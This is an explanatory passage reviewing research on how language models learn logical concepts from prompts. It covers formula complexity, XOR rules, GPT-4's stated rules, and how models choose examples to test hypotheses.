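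*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether concepts with longer logical formulas are harder for language models to learn from prompts. The researchers invented a quantity word, "bnik", and showed models 20 labelled examples of its use. In one example, Alice has 10 of 15 apples, which is labelled as "bnik" of them. The meanings ranged from "fewer than 5", whose shortest formula has one operator, to combinations whose shortest formulas have five. The researchers tested 18 concepts at each length.

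| Model | Accuracy with one operator | Accuracy with five operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen2 (72 billion parameters) | 90% | 74% |

Across the four models tested, the correlation between formula length and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, though each correlation was calculated from only five averages. The formulas used AND and OR but not XOR. Formula length was also confounded with separability. "Fewer than 5" needs one threshold on a number, while "between 5 and 10" has a longer formula and needs two thresholds, so either property could explain the drop in accuracy.

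Concepts can differ in difficulty even when their formulas are the same length. *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a longer version of the work, compared "more than" with "less than" at several stages of a model's training. These two match in formula length and separability, but the model was more accurate on "more than" at every stage tested. People also find "less than" harder.

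*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that GPT-4 followed a single bit when the examples fitted both that bit and a majority vote of three others. It used the majority vote when the examples fitted only that rule. Both rules are linearly separable, so separability doesn't explain the preference for the simpler one.

#### XOR in prompts

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested ten language models on rules that included XOR, using a task that Piantadosi and colleagues designed for people in 2016. The learner sees about 75 objects that vary in colour, shape and size, and has to work out which are "wudsy". Of the 112 rules, 34 combine features with AND, OR, NOT or XOR. For these 34 rules, GPT-4 classified 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. GPT-4 did not fall into the bottom quarter of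 human scores on any of the 34.

High accuracy does not prove that GPT-4 learned the XOR rules. With three colours and three shapes, only about one object in nine is a blue circle, so a learner that mistook "a circle or blue but not both" for OR would still be right about 89% of the time. Even if all of GPT-4's errors had been on the three XOR rules the paper lists, its average accuracy on them would have been about 85%, so an average over all the rules could hide this mistake.

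GPT-4 did much worse on XOR when it had to state the rule, as measured by how many of the known labels its final rule explained.

| True rule | Labels that GPT-4's stated rule explained |
|---|---|
| circle OR blue | 100% |
| small AND blue | 100% |
| circle AND blue | 85% |
| blue OR small | 70% |
| circle XOR not blue | 74% |
| circle XOR blue | 71% |
| NOT (circle XOR blue) | 53% |

When the rule was "circle XOR blue", the model proposed large green circles and medium yellow circles, which is a worse answer than OR would have been. It also missed some ANDs and ORs, but it never came close to a correct XOR rule. Loo and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether people state XOR rules any better, because the original study did not analyse people's descriptions.

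Newer models state rules more reliably. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 models did better than GPT-4 on the same task, although it doesn't give separate results for XOR. GPT-4's failures are therefore weak evidence about models from 2026. The Llama models' answers also correlated only weakly with people's, so a model can learn the same rules as people without making the same mistakes while learning them.

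#### Choosing the examples

In all of these tasks, someone else chooses the examples. A learner that can choose its own could ask about the pink elephant. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose examples to find a hidden rule about three numbers, such as "all odd". The models had up to 45 turns to propose triples and learn whether they fitted the rule. Success ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that reasoned at length before answering did much better. Many models mainly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompts that encouraged models to try opposites or consider the alternative raised average success from 42% to 56%.

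This habit would not necessarily stop a model from detecting an XOR. If the model's guess is "pink or an elephant, or both", it predicts that a pink elephant will fit, so testing one exposes the mistake. The habit does more harm when the guess is too narrow. If the guess is "pink but not an elephant" and the rule is "pink", the model can keep testing pink objects that aren't elephants without ever getting a result that contradicts its guess.
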